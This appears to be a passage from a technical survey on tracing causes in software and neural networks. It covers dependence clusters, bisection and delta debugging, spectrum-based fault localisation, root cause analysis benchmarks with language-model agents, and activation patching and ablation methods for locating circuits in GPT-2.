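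In the slice-size study, better pointer analysis made slices only slightly smaller, which gives some reason to think that crude pointer analysis is not the main cause of large slices. But that study compared one approximation with another. An analyser could establish that the program never changes encoder partway through only if it took into account what barcodes are for, and Binkley and colleagues considered this beyond the tools of the time.

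Watching a program run, as ORBS does, avoids false dependences but can miss real ones that the tests never exercise. The difference between a static slice and an observed slice, such as the one for bash, therefore does not measure the static slicer's error.

A more practical test is whether dependences help predict where programmers will fix a fault. Beszédes and colleagues took 240 changes that had made WebKit fail its tests and matched each with the later change that fixed the problem. On average, 17,203 functions depended on the code in the first change, just under 19% of the total. They included 84% of the functions programmers modified in the fix. A random selection of the same size would include about 19% on average, so the dependences were informative. However, 17,000 functions are far too many to check by hand. The coarse method should in theory miss nothing, so the other 16% may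 reflect connections the analyser could not detect, or unrelated edits made at the same time as the fix.

They then repeated the test while ignoring the 256 functions that make the most calls. The sets became 12% smaller and the share of modified functions they included fell to 78%, but in more than three-quarters of the cases the prediction was as good as before. Many of the dependences that passed through these functions were evidently irrelevant to the fault. One of the functions was little more than a long list of alternatives with a call for each. In seven cases, though, the prediction got worse by more than half.

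### Which clusters can refactoring break?

Refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, is most promising when a cluster results from the way someone wrote the program, which researchers call dependence pollution. In pc2c, for example, giving each function its own string for its result would remove the needless connections. Hamilton found a cluster covering 70.6% of ed, and earlier researchers had proposed grouping the operations that affect ed's main data structure. This might break the cluster into smaller ones, but most commands in a text editor have to work on the same text, so some of the mutual dependence would probably remain.

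In other cases the task itself requires the dependence. However the interest loop is written, each balance depends on the one before. Much larger clusters can also have a clear purpose. Islam and colleagues looked for coherent clusters, in which all the statements depend on the same code and also affect the same code. Even under this strict definition, 23 of their 30 programs had a cluster that covered at least a tenth of the program. In acct, a program for monitoring processes, each of the five largest clusters corresponded to a specific piece of functionality. WebKit's developers also helped connect its clusters to the system's architecture, although some of the clusters' members puzzled them. Breaking up clusters like these could separate code that belongs together.

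It can also be hard to tell whether refactoring has worked. The earlier study of 45 programs found a cluster covering about 80% of GNU Chess, while Hamilton found one covering about 20% and suggested that the developers might have refactored the code in between. They may have, but the earlier study did not report which version it used, and bc's giant cluster also disappeared between the two studies even though its code had not changed.

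## How is the cause of a failure traced to code?

A slice contains everything that could have affected a wrong value, which in a large program is often too much to read. Engineers can usually narrow the search by comparing the failure with a case that works, such as an earlier version of the code or a test that still passes.

### Bisection

Suppose a test passed on Monday and fails on Friday, and programmers made 1,024 changes, or commits, in between. An engineer runs the test on the version halfway through. If it fails, the commit that broke it is in the first half; otherwise, it is in the second. Each test halves the number of commits that could be responsible, so ten tests leave only one. This search is called bisection, and the version control system Git has had a command for it since 2005.

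*Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google searches for the commit that caused a test failure in its monorepo, a single repository that holds all the source code. Running every test on every commit would take too much computing power, so Google runs tests at intervals and skips those that the latest commits could not have affected. When a test fails, any commit since its last run may have caused the failure.

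Flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code, make bisection unreliable. If commit 800 caused the failure but the test happens to fail at commit 500, bisection discards every later commit, including the right one. Often no commit caused the failure. In a study of 13,600 test failures at Google, about 40% were flakes. Rerunning the test helps, since a test that fails by chance 20% of the time has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing six times in a row. But reruns multiply the computing time, and Henderson and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving as they added more.

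Their alternative keeps a probability for every commit, plus one for the possibility that no commit caused the failure. With four commits, each of the five possibilities might start at 20%. Suppose the test fails at commit 2 and has a flake rate of 20%. The test was certain to fail if commit 1 or 2 broke it, and had a 20% chance of failing otherwise. Bayes' rule raises commits 1 and 2 to about 38% each and lowers the other three possibilities to about 8% each. Plain bisection would have ruled out those three. A pass at commit 2 would rule out commits 1 and 2, because the method assumes that a broken test always fails.

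The search next tests a commit near the point where the probabilities, added up from the first commit, reach one half. Google's version also gives higher starting probabilities to commits that changed files closely connected to the test, and it uses the test's history to help estimate the chance of a flake.

When a commit had caused the failure, this method found it 97.5% of the time, compared with 96.1% for plain bisection. Most of its advantage came from the flakes. Only plain bisection without reruns needed fewer test runs overall. The comparison may favour the new method, because the researchers drew the test cases from its own earlier answers that many reruns had confirmed. *Git Bayesect* (2026) applies the same idea to changes in a failure rate, such as when a machine-learning pipeline's pass rate on an evaluation drops from 95% to 75%.

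Google treats the version at which a test starts to fail as the cause of the failure, but that version may only have exposed an older mistake. If commit 400 adds a function that cannot handle an empty list, and commit 900 is the first to pass it one, bisection will find commit 900. Bisection will also report only the later of two changes that are harmless alone but fail together. If the changes have no fixed order, as with settings that someone can switch on separately, halving the set of changes may not work, because the two can land in different halves and neither half will fail alone.

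### Delta debugging

Delta debugging, which ORBS's developers also tried for slicing, can find combinations like these. Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt described it in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002). It starts with a set of items that together cause a failure, such as code changes, lines of an input file or a user's actions, and removes as many as it can:

1. Split the set into two chunks and test each chunk alone. If one fails, discard everything else and start again with that chunk.
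2. If no chunk fails alone, test the set with each chunk left out in turn. If it still fails without one of them, discard that chunk and continue with the rest.
3. If neither step removes anything, split each chunk in half and repeat both steps.
4. Stop when every chunk is a single item and leaving out any one of them makes the failure disappear.

Suppose there are eight changes and the program fails only when it includes both change 3 and change 6. The tool tests changes 1–4 and changes 5–8 separately, and both halves pass. It then splits each half into pairs, and every pair passes too. However, the program still fails when the tool removes changes 1 and 2, and again when it also removes 7 and 8. The tool then works through the remaining four changes one at a time and discards 4 and 5, leaving 3 and 6. The whole search takes 16 tests if the tool remembers earlier results, whereas bisection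 needs three to find one commit among eight.

In the best case, when a single item causes the failure, the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of items, so 1,024 items need about 20 tests. In the worst case, it grows with the square of the number of items, so 1,024 items could take more than a million. The search is slow when many tests are inconclusive, for example because a partial set of changes doesn't compile. In practice, it can be much faster than the worst case. Zeller and Hildebrandt reduced 95 user actions that crashed the Mozilla browser to three, and an 896-line web page to the one line that caused the failure, in 139 test runs altogether. The method guarantees only that no single remaining item can be removed without losing the failure. Removing two at once might still leave a smaller set that fails.

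The same kind of search can work inside a single change. *binary search debugging of compilers*, a post on the comp.compilers forum, describes a plan to change how a programming language treats variables in loops. The compiler can apply the new rule to some loops and the old rule to others, so a binary search can find the loop that makes a test fail. The search can then switch that loop back to the old rule and look for another. A variation finds groups of loops that make the test fail only when they all use the new rule.

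### Ranking statements by test results

Spectrum-based fault localisation needs only one version of the program and a set of tests. A tool records which statements each test runs, then gives high scores to the statements that failing tests run often and passing tests run rarely. The most popular formulas include Ochiai, named after the author of a 1957 study of Japanese soles:

score(*s*) = failed(*s*) / √(total failed × (failed(*s*) + passed(*s*)))

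Here failed(*s*) and passed(*s*) are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run statement *s*. Suppose 4 tests fail and 12 pass. If all 16 tests run a statement, it scores 4 / √(4 × 16) = 0.5. If only the 4 failing tests run it, it scores 4 / √(4 × 4) = 1. If only 2 of the failing tests and no passing tests run it, it scores 2 / √(4 × 2) ≈ 0.71.

These scores measure correlation, so code that handles errors may score 1 because it runs only after something has gone wrong. Statements that always run together get the same score, even if only one of them is faulty. When a program has several faults, some can hide others. *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* (2023) reduces this problem by repeatedly choosing smaller sets of tests. Flaky tests also cause trouble. In *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (2023),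 80.3% of them executed different statements from run to run.

Mutation-based methods make small edits, called mutations, to each statement and check which edits change the test results. This is closer to the counterfactual definition of dependence, but it requires rerunning the tests for every edit.

### How well do rankings work on real faults?

Researchers had mostly tested these methods on faults that they or their tools had put into programs. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, compared seven methods on 2,995 such faults and 310 real ones from open-source Java programs. They created each artificial fault by mutating code that programmers had changed to fix a real fault, so both kinds were in the same places. The table shows the average percentage of all statements that a programmer would have to check, in ranked order, to reach the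 first faulty one.

| Method | Artificial faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | 5.14% | 4.05% |
| Metallaxis (mutation-based) | 4.32% | 7.53% |
| MUSE (mutation-based) | 7.81% | 20.61% |

Metallaxis was the best of the seven methods on artificial faults but one of the worst on real ones. Earlier studies had made ten claims about which of two methods was better. On real faults, the opposite was true for four of the ten, and the other six differences were too small to be statistically significant.

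Mutation-based methods locate artificial faults more easily than real ones, partly because a mutation can undo an artificial fault. If the fault turned *a* + *b* into *a* − *b*, another mutation can turn it back, and the tests then pass. A single mutation almost never fixes a real fault. About 10% of real faults also involved a statement that the tool could not mutate, so mutation-based methods ranked those statements last. These cases badly worsened Metallaxis's average, although it did slightly better than the other methods on most real faults.

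In a program with 10,000 statements, an average of 4% means reading about 400. Pearson and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of practitioners said that a ranking was useful only if the fault was in the top ten. DStar, a method that performed about as well as Ochiai, put at least one faulty statement in its top ten for 39% of 395 real faults, and all of the faulty statements there for only 23%. Combining spectrum-based and mutation-based scores raised these figures to 45% and 26%. Better formulas seem unlikely to raise them much, since the choice of formula made almost no difference among the spectrum-based methods.

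Another difficulty is that about 30% of the fixes only added code. If a programmer forgot to check for an empty list, for example, the program has no faulty statement to find. Pearson and colleagues counted a ranking as correct if it pointed to a place where the missing code could go, but a programmer who looked there might see nothing wrong.

In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Chris Parnin and Alessandro Orso tested whether rankings help people debug. They asked 34 graduate students to find faults in a Tetris game and an XML parser, and compared those who had a ranked list of statements with those who had only ordinary debugging tools. Experts were faster with the list, but moving the faulty statement up or down the list made no significant difference. Participants often jumped around the list instead of reading it in order, and they did not always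 recognise the fault when they saw the faulty statement. The study was small and covered only two faults, but the results suggest that the faulty statement's rank is a poor measure of how useful the list is.

### Cause-effect chains

In *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs* (2002), Zeller tried to explain how a fault leads to a failure, which a ranking does not do. He applied delta debugging to the program's state, meaning the values of all its variables while it runs.

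The method compares a failing run with a similar passing run. A tool pauses both at the same point and lists every variable whose value differs. It then copies some of the values from the passing run into the failing one and lets the program continue. If the failure disappears, it depended on at least one of the differences removed. The tool keeps narrowing the set until only one difference is left, then repeats the search at other points in the run. The differences it isolates form a chain from the input to the failure. Activation patching, described in the next section, copies values between runs of a neural network in much the same way.

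Zeller's main example was a crash in the C compiler GCC. The compiler crashed on a short program but worked if someone deleted "+ 1.0" from one of the program's expressions. Later in the run, the crash depended on a difference in the compiler's internal tree for this expression. Later still, it depended on a pointer that made the tree loop back on itself, and the compiler followed the loop until it crashed.

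Not every cause in this chain is a mistake. Adding 1.0 is legal in C, so a programmer still has to work out that the compiler first went wrong when it created the loop. The tool also has to match the variables in the two runs, which is hard when one run has created objects that the other has not. Copying only some of the variables can create an impossible state, which may cause an unrelated crash.

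### Measuring the strength of a dependence

Most slicing tools treat every dependence alike, even if one change in a thousand would affect the output. Lee, Binkley and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Program Dependence Analysis*, estimate how strong each dependence is. Their tool replaces one variable's value with a random one while the program runs, records which other variables then behave differently, and repeats this with other values, variables and test inputs. The strength of *B*'s dependence on *A* is

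P(*B* changes | *A* is made to change) − P(*B* changes | *A* is kept the same)

To estimate these probabilities, the tool first infers a graph of which variables directly affect which others. It uses this graph to separate the effect of *A* on *B* from the effects of anything that influences both.

In a program that counts words and lines, for example, the check for a new line depends only weakly on the character just read, because replacing one letter with another doesn't change the result. The measured strength of a dependence also varies with the tests. If every test contains a single word, the code that detects the end of a word will seem to have little influence.

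To find faults, Lee and colleagues measure how strongly each variable affects the output in failing tests and subtract its average effect in passing tests. They illustrate the advantage over Ochiai with this program, whose third line is wrong:

```
1  a = 3
2  b = 4
3  c = a % 3 + 1
4  return c
```

Every run executes the first three lines, so Ochiai gives them equal scores. The causal method ranks line 3 first because any change to `c` changes the output, line 1 second because only some changes to `a` do, and line 2 last because `b` has no effect. The order would have been the same if the mistake had been in line 1, because the strength of a dependence doesn't by itself show whether a value is wrong. This is why the comparison with passing tests matters.

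The researchers tested the method on 92 artificial faults in seven C programs of 135 to 512 lines, with one to four failing tests per fault. On average, Ochiai gave about 20 program elements the same score as the faulty one, so its results depend on how the researchers order tied elements.

| Method | Faults ranked first | Faults in top 5 | Faults in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal dependence | 8 | 27 | 43 |
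| Ochiai, average position among ties | 3 | 17 | 31 |
| Ochiai, ties in line order | 10 | 18 | 40 |

The paper's claim to rank more than twice as many faults first depends on giving tied lines their average position. If a programmer reads tied lines in order instead, Ochiai ranks slightly more faults first and nearly as many in the top ten.

The results also varied between programs. In an aircraft collision-avoidance program that is mostly a series of calculations, the causal method put 23 of 34 faults in the top ten, compared with 10 for Ochiai using average positions. In a program that finds and replaces text, it put 9 of 24 in the top ten, compared with 13 for Ochiai. That program contains many circular dependences, and the tool has to remove some of the links because the causal graph cannot contain cycles. This could be a serious limitation, since dependence clusters are common in larger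 programs. Pearson and colleagues found that the methods that did best on artificial faults did not stay ahead on real ones, which is another reason for caution.

### Failures across many services

Large online products often consist of many services, which are separate programs that call one another over a network. If a shop's checkout page fails, engineers first look for the service where the problem began. They use logs, metrics such as memory use, and traces that show which service called which. Engineers call this search root cause analysis, though it usually leads them to a component rather than a line of code.

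*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on RCAtlas, a benchmark of 90 cases from eight public datasets. The correct answer is a service in 59 cases, a pod (a running copy of a service) in 20 and a node (one of the machines) in 11. Each method receives data from the failure and from an earlier, normal period, and returns a ranked list of suspected causes. The language-model results in the table are averages over three mid-tier models.

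| Method | First suspect correct |
|---|---|
| Codex, a general coding agent that writes its own analysis code | 77% |
| One call to a language model, with the evidence supplied | 65% |
| Best published agent built for root cause analysis | 53% |
| Best method without a language model | 39% |
| Random ranking | 5.5% |

The specialised agents did worse partly because their designers had decided in advance what the agents would examine. The best of them follows built-in procedures, and if the procedure it chooses has no step for reading logs, it does not read them. In one case where the logs were decisive, a shop's cart service recorded 43 refused connections to the inventory service before the failure and 609 during it. The errors appeared in the cart and on the web page, but the inventory service was the cause. A model that received the whole case in a single call cited this log entry and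 named the right service.

These figures probably overstate how well the methods would work on an ordinary incident. People introduced the faults deliberately, often with tools made for the purpose. Bi and colleagues also rejected 194 of the 542 cases they screened, most often because the earlier period was not normal or the data contained no evidence of the fault. Engineers cannot reject an incident for those reasons.

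OpenRCA, an older benchmark with 335 cases, has more detailed answers, which include the component, the reason for its failure and the time the problem began, within a 30-minute window. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), the best model in the original study solved only about 11% of the cases. That figure is not comparable with the RCAtlas results, because the models were older and RCAtlas checks only the component. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) found that OpenRCA's own agent often failed to examine all the files and tended to choose the first anomaly it found. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), Riddell, Riddell and colleagues tested six language models on OpenRCA and another dataset and identified 16 common kinds of reasoning failure.

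An engineer who has correctly identified the service that failed may have much of the work left to do. A service can fail because its machine ran out of memory, in which case there may be no faulty code. If the code is at fault, the engineer still has to find the commit or statement responsible, and bisection will help only if a test reproduces the failure.

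## How do ablation and activation patching find the parts of a network that matter?

Zeller explained a compiler crash by copying values from a passing run into a failing one. Researchers can do the same more easily with a neural network, because every run uses the same heads and layers and they don't have to match up variables between runs. In the simplest experiments, which need only one prompt, researchers remove a component and check whether the output changes.

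### Ablation

An engineer can delete a line of code, but a researcher who removes, or ablates, a component of a neural network has to choose a replacement for its output, because later layers always receive some value from it. Li and Janson (2024) compare the usual choices in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation uses its average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt drawn at random from the set.

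Suppose a head always adds between 9 and 11 to one of the numbers in the residual stream, and 10 on average. Zero ablation removes the whole contribution, so it tests whether the output needs the head to contribute anything at all. If the later layers only work properly when the head adds about 10, the output will suffer even if the variation between 9 and 11 makes no difference to it. Mean ablation keeps the 10 and removes only the variation, so it tests whether the output needs the information that changes from prompt to prompt.

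An average can also be a value that never occurs. A neuron whose activation is 0 on half the prompts and 8 on the other half has a mean of 4, which the later layers may never have received. Resample ablation avoids this by using the activation from another real prompt, and tests whether the output depends on which prompt the value came from. However, the new value carries information about the other prompt, which may interfere with the rest of the network's computation.

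### Activation patching

Activation patching also takes the new value from another prompt, but the researcher chooses that prompt to differ from the first in one particular way. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure in three runs:

1. Clean run: run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save, or cache, its activations.
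2. Corrupted run: run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
3. Patched run: run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the clean run. The later layers then compute their outputs from the new value.

The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest and gives each a score:

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

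Here LD is the logit difference, in this case the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A component scores 0 if patching it changes nothing and 1 if it brings back the whole difference. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and that patching four components gives these invented results:

| Activation restored | Logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
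| None | −2 | 0 |
| An early MLP layer | 1 | 0.5 |
| A middle head | −1.4 | 0.1 |
| A late head | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Another late head | −3.2 | −0.2 |

The last head has a negative score because its clean activation makes "Paris" less likely relative to "Rome". The scores do not have to add up to 1, and here they add up to 1.15. They can overlap because the first late head's clean activation may already contain what the early MLP layer computed.

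Scoring each component takes one more run per pair of prompts. Testing every head in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, would take 144 runs per pair, and testing every neuron would take far more. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and moving to smaller ones where the effects are large.

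Denoising restores a clean activation in a corrupted run to test for sufficiency. Noising inserts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test for necessity.

Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show how noising and denoising can give different results. An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. The corrupted prompt is two random words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words (the vectors that enter the first layer), since corrupting any of them breaks the answer. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its saved activation already reflects both words. Restoring the head alone fails because "Peace" is still missing. A high denoising score for one component therefore doesn't mean that earlier components are unimportant.

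### Causal tracing of facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of denoising called causal tracing to find where a model recalls facts. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", they made the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the tokens in "The Space Needle" instead of writing a second prompt. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings. They then restored the clean state of the residual stream at one layer and one token at a time.

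They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state raised that probability most in two places. One was in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, since the model computes its answer there. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where restoring the state at layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

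The MLPs seemed to account for most of the effect at this earlier site. Restoring their outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues also restored a clean state while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, but those in higher layers mostly kept theirs, so the low-layer states evidently act through the middle-layer MLPs. The researchers proposed that these MLPs retrieve what the model has learned about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also edited facts by changing the weights of a middle-layer MLP, but this doesn't establish whether tracing shows where best to edit.

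The experiment depends on how much noise the researcher adds. Meng and colleagues reported that their results held under different noise settings, but Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that with only slightly less noise, the model could recover the right answer without any restoration. They also advise against the name "causal tracing", because some researchers use it for any kind of denoising.

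### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

Patching a head affects every later component that uses its output, so the score does not show which of those components matter. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to separate the effects that pass through different components. They used it to search GPT-2 Small for a circuit, a set of components and connections that together carry out one behaviour.

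The behaviour was to finish a sentence that mentions two people, one of them twice. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher probability than the other 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues argue that the circuit roughly follows a simple procedure: find all the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

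To test the path from a head to a later component, they ran the model on the sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "Alice", "Bob" and "Carol". They then ran the original sentence again, but changed the later component's input to what it would have been if the head had produced its output from the altered sentence. The change could pass through MLPs, but not through other heads. Everything after the later component ran as usual. A large fall in the logit difference meant the path mattered.

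They started at the output and worked backwards, much as a slicer does. In their notation, head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

**Heads that affect the logits directly.** Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, had large positive effects. At the last token they attended mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. To check whether these heads copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would add to the logits if it attended only to one name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called the three heads name mover heads. Two others, 10.7 and 11.10, lowered the logits of the names they attended to, which made the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it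 is wrong.

**Heads that direct the name movers.** A head decides where to attend by comparing a query vector at its own position with a key vector at each earlier one, then collects a value vector from the positions it attends to. An earlier head can influence any of these three vectors. Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four heads that mattered. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named these S-inhibition heads because they normally turn attention away from the subject (S).

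**Heads that detect the repeated name.** The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so that position must already contain information that the name is a repeat. Patching the paths into these heads' values revealed two pairs of heads that supply it. The duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, while the induction heads attend to the word after the first "John". The induction heads can locate that word because previous token heads have copied information about each word to the position after it. Wang and colleagues traced the previous token heads through the induction heads' keys.

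These heads mostly pass on the position of the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues gave them activations from sentences with the repeated name in a different place, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they altered the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using a different name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect.

The seventh class is the backup name movers, which take over when someone ablates the name movers. The complete circuit has 26 heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages over the sentences with three different names. They used these sentences because averages over the ordinary ones would have preserved the fact that one name appears twice, which the circuit has to detect. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

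The account leaves out the MLPs. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of those later MLPs together left the model unable to do the task. A researcher who tested them only one at a time could wrongly conclude that the task hardly needs them.

### Automated edge pruning

Finding a circuit by hand takes many experiments and much judgement. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC. A connection, or edge, from component A to component B is A's contribution to what B reads from the residual stream, and a program can replace that contribution while leaving the rest unchanged.

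ACDC resembles ORBS, the tool that slices a program by deleting lines and rerunning the tests:

1. Save the model's activations on a set of corrupted prompts.
2. Start at the output. Replace one incoming edge with its corrupted value and run the clean prompts.
3. If the output moves further from the full model's output by less than a chosen threshold, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, restore it.
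4. Test the remaining edges into that component in the same way, then move to earlier components until none are left.

ACDC compares outputs using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of *P* log(*P*/*Q*) over all possible next tokens, where *P* is the full model's probability for the token and *Q* is the reduced model's. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

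In one task, GPT-2 Small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in the published circuit.

The search takes a lot of computation because it tests the edges one at a time. With 100 prompts, 32,000 tests would mean running the model on 3.2 million prompts. The number of edges also grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so doubling the number of layers at the same width would give about four times as many edges and make each run take longer. Gradient-based estimates avoid most of these runs.

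ACDC's results also depend on its settings. In two tiny transformers built to carry out a known algorithm, it recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced edge activations with zeros but did badly when it replaced them with corrupted ones. In one case, the order in which it tested edges changed the result. This is expected if two components can do the same job, because the search can discard whichever it tests first and must then keep the other. ACDC also found the negative name movers only with very small thresholds.

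Conmy and colleagues add that the hand-made circuits they used as correct answers probably contain mistakes. The one for indirect objects has 1,041 edges, some of which may be unnecessary.

### How the set-up changes the result

A patching experiment can only trace the difference between its two prompts, so the choice of which words to change matters. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John" to "Mary" in indirect-object sentences, their experiments missed most of the three name movers. This change makes "John" the right answer, so the experiment traces information about which of the two names to output and where that name is. When they instead replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with new names, which traces where the model handles the names themselves, almost every version of the method found all three name movers.

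Zhang and Nanda also repeated the fact-tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, comparing random noise with swapping one subject for another. When they used noise, the effect of restoring MLP outputs peaked clearly around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had found. The peak was hardly visible when they swapped subjects, and the noise peaks were two to five times as high. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, swapping gave sharper results than noise.

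The choice of metric can even reverse a ranking. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, then divided by the total for the subject's middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

With noise, the last subject token matters more than the middle tokens if the researcher measures probability, but less if they measure the logit difference. So the claim that the model recalls facts at the last subject token looks weaker than the first experiment suggested.

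One reason for such disagreements is that the same change in a logit can change the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting probability. If the other logits stay the same, adding 2 to the logit of an answer raises its probability from 0.1% to 0.7%, or from 30% to 76%. A component that adds 2 in both cases will therefore seem far more important in the second when measured by probability.

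Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted run gave the right name a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022, short of the −0.027 cutoff for detection. Measuring the logit difference, which has no such floor, did detect it.

Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda, but it can also mislead. In the invented Paris example, a patch that just damages the model might make "Paris" and "Rome" equally likely. The logit difference would rise from −2 to 0, a recovery of 0.33, even though the patch restored no knowledge of the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers' logits separately to catch this.

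Patching several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of patching each one alone. Meng and colleagues had restored the MLP outputs of several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer alone and adding up the effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high. The peak for single layers was fairly weak. The layers may do something jointly that none can do alone, or restoring them all may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. In either case, the result describes the window as a whole rather than any single layer.

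### Unnatural activations

Random noise produces embeddings that did not occur in training, so the model's components may stop working normally. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in the indirect-object circuit. On clean sentences, the name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" made them attend to "John" instead, as they should. When noise was added to the second "John", they split their attention, giving 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John".

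Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered the whole logit difference when the corruption swapped names, but only about half of it when the corruption added noise. Noise also made one duplicate token head, 0.10, look harmful, although it normally helps. The head may have failed because its layer receives the noisy embeddings directly.

Ablation has the same problem. Li and Janson distinguish two ways replacing an activation can do damage. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing introduces false information, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or may conflict with the output of other components and disrupt later layers. Only deletion shows how much a component matters, but most ablation experiments measure both effects together.

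Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by choosing the least harmful constant. If *M*(*x*) is the model's output on prompt *x*, and *M*(*x*, *a*) is its output when the component has the value *a*, the method uses

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of *L*(*M*(*x*, *a*), *M*(*x*))

where *L* measures how far apart the two outputs are. Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. In theory, no other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average. Resampling, for example, does the average of the damage from many different constants, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. Any extra damage must come from spoofing, because the optimal constant gives away no more about the prompt than the others do.

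They tested this on the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small, using indirect-object sentences.

| Method compared with optimal ablation | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of the method's (median component) |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 11.1% |
| Resample ablation | 17.7% |
| Mean ablation | 33.0% |

For a typical component, then, spoofing accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation. Of the ablation methods compared, optimal ablation also gave the ranking of components closest to the one from patching with carefully matched sentences. Its rank correlation with patching was 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation. Optimal ablation is therefore useful for tasks where matched prompts are hard to write.

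Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation does not remove spoofing entirely, since any replacement value may give the model some information. The method can also make a component look less important than it is. If the right answer to every prompt in the set were "Paris", a constant that always favoured "Paris" could do the component's job without any information about the prompt.

### Recent uses

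Researchers still patch activations directly. *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the method to locate activations that carry factual knowledge and to check whether they fit a structure proposed in advance. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) applies it to idioms. It adds up the probabilities of all the continuations that fit an idiom's figurative meaning, does the same for the literal meaning, and measures how each total changes after an intervention. These totals let researchers study tasks in which no single word is the right answer, but they have the same weaknesses as any other measure based on probability.

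"Activation patching" can also mean changing activations to steer a model's behaviour, rather than to trace which components produced it, so reports of patching on larger models may not be about tracing. *PatchBench* (2026), for example, evaluates four steering methods under this name on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and on the larger Llama-4-Scout. Zhang and Nanda tested their advice only on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

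Researchers also still use GPT-2 Small and the indirect-object task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses them partly because the model sometimes fails at the task. It reports an accuracy of 79.7%. This is lower than the 99.3% reported by Wang and colleagues, probably because they required only that the right name score higher than the other name.

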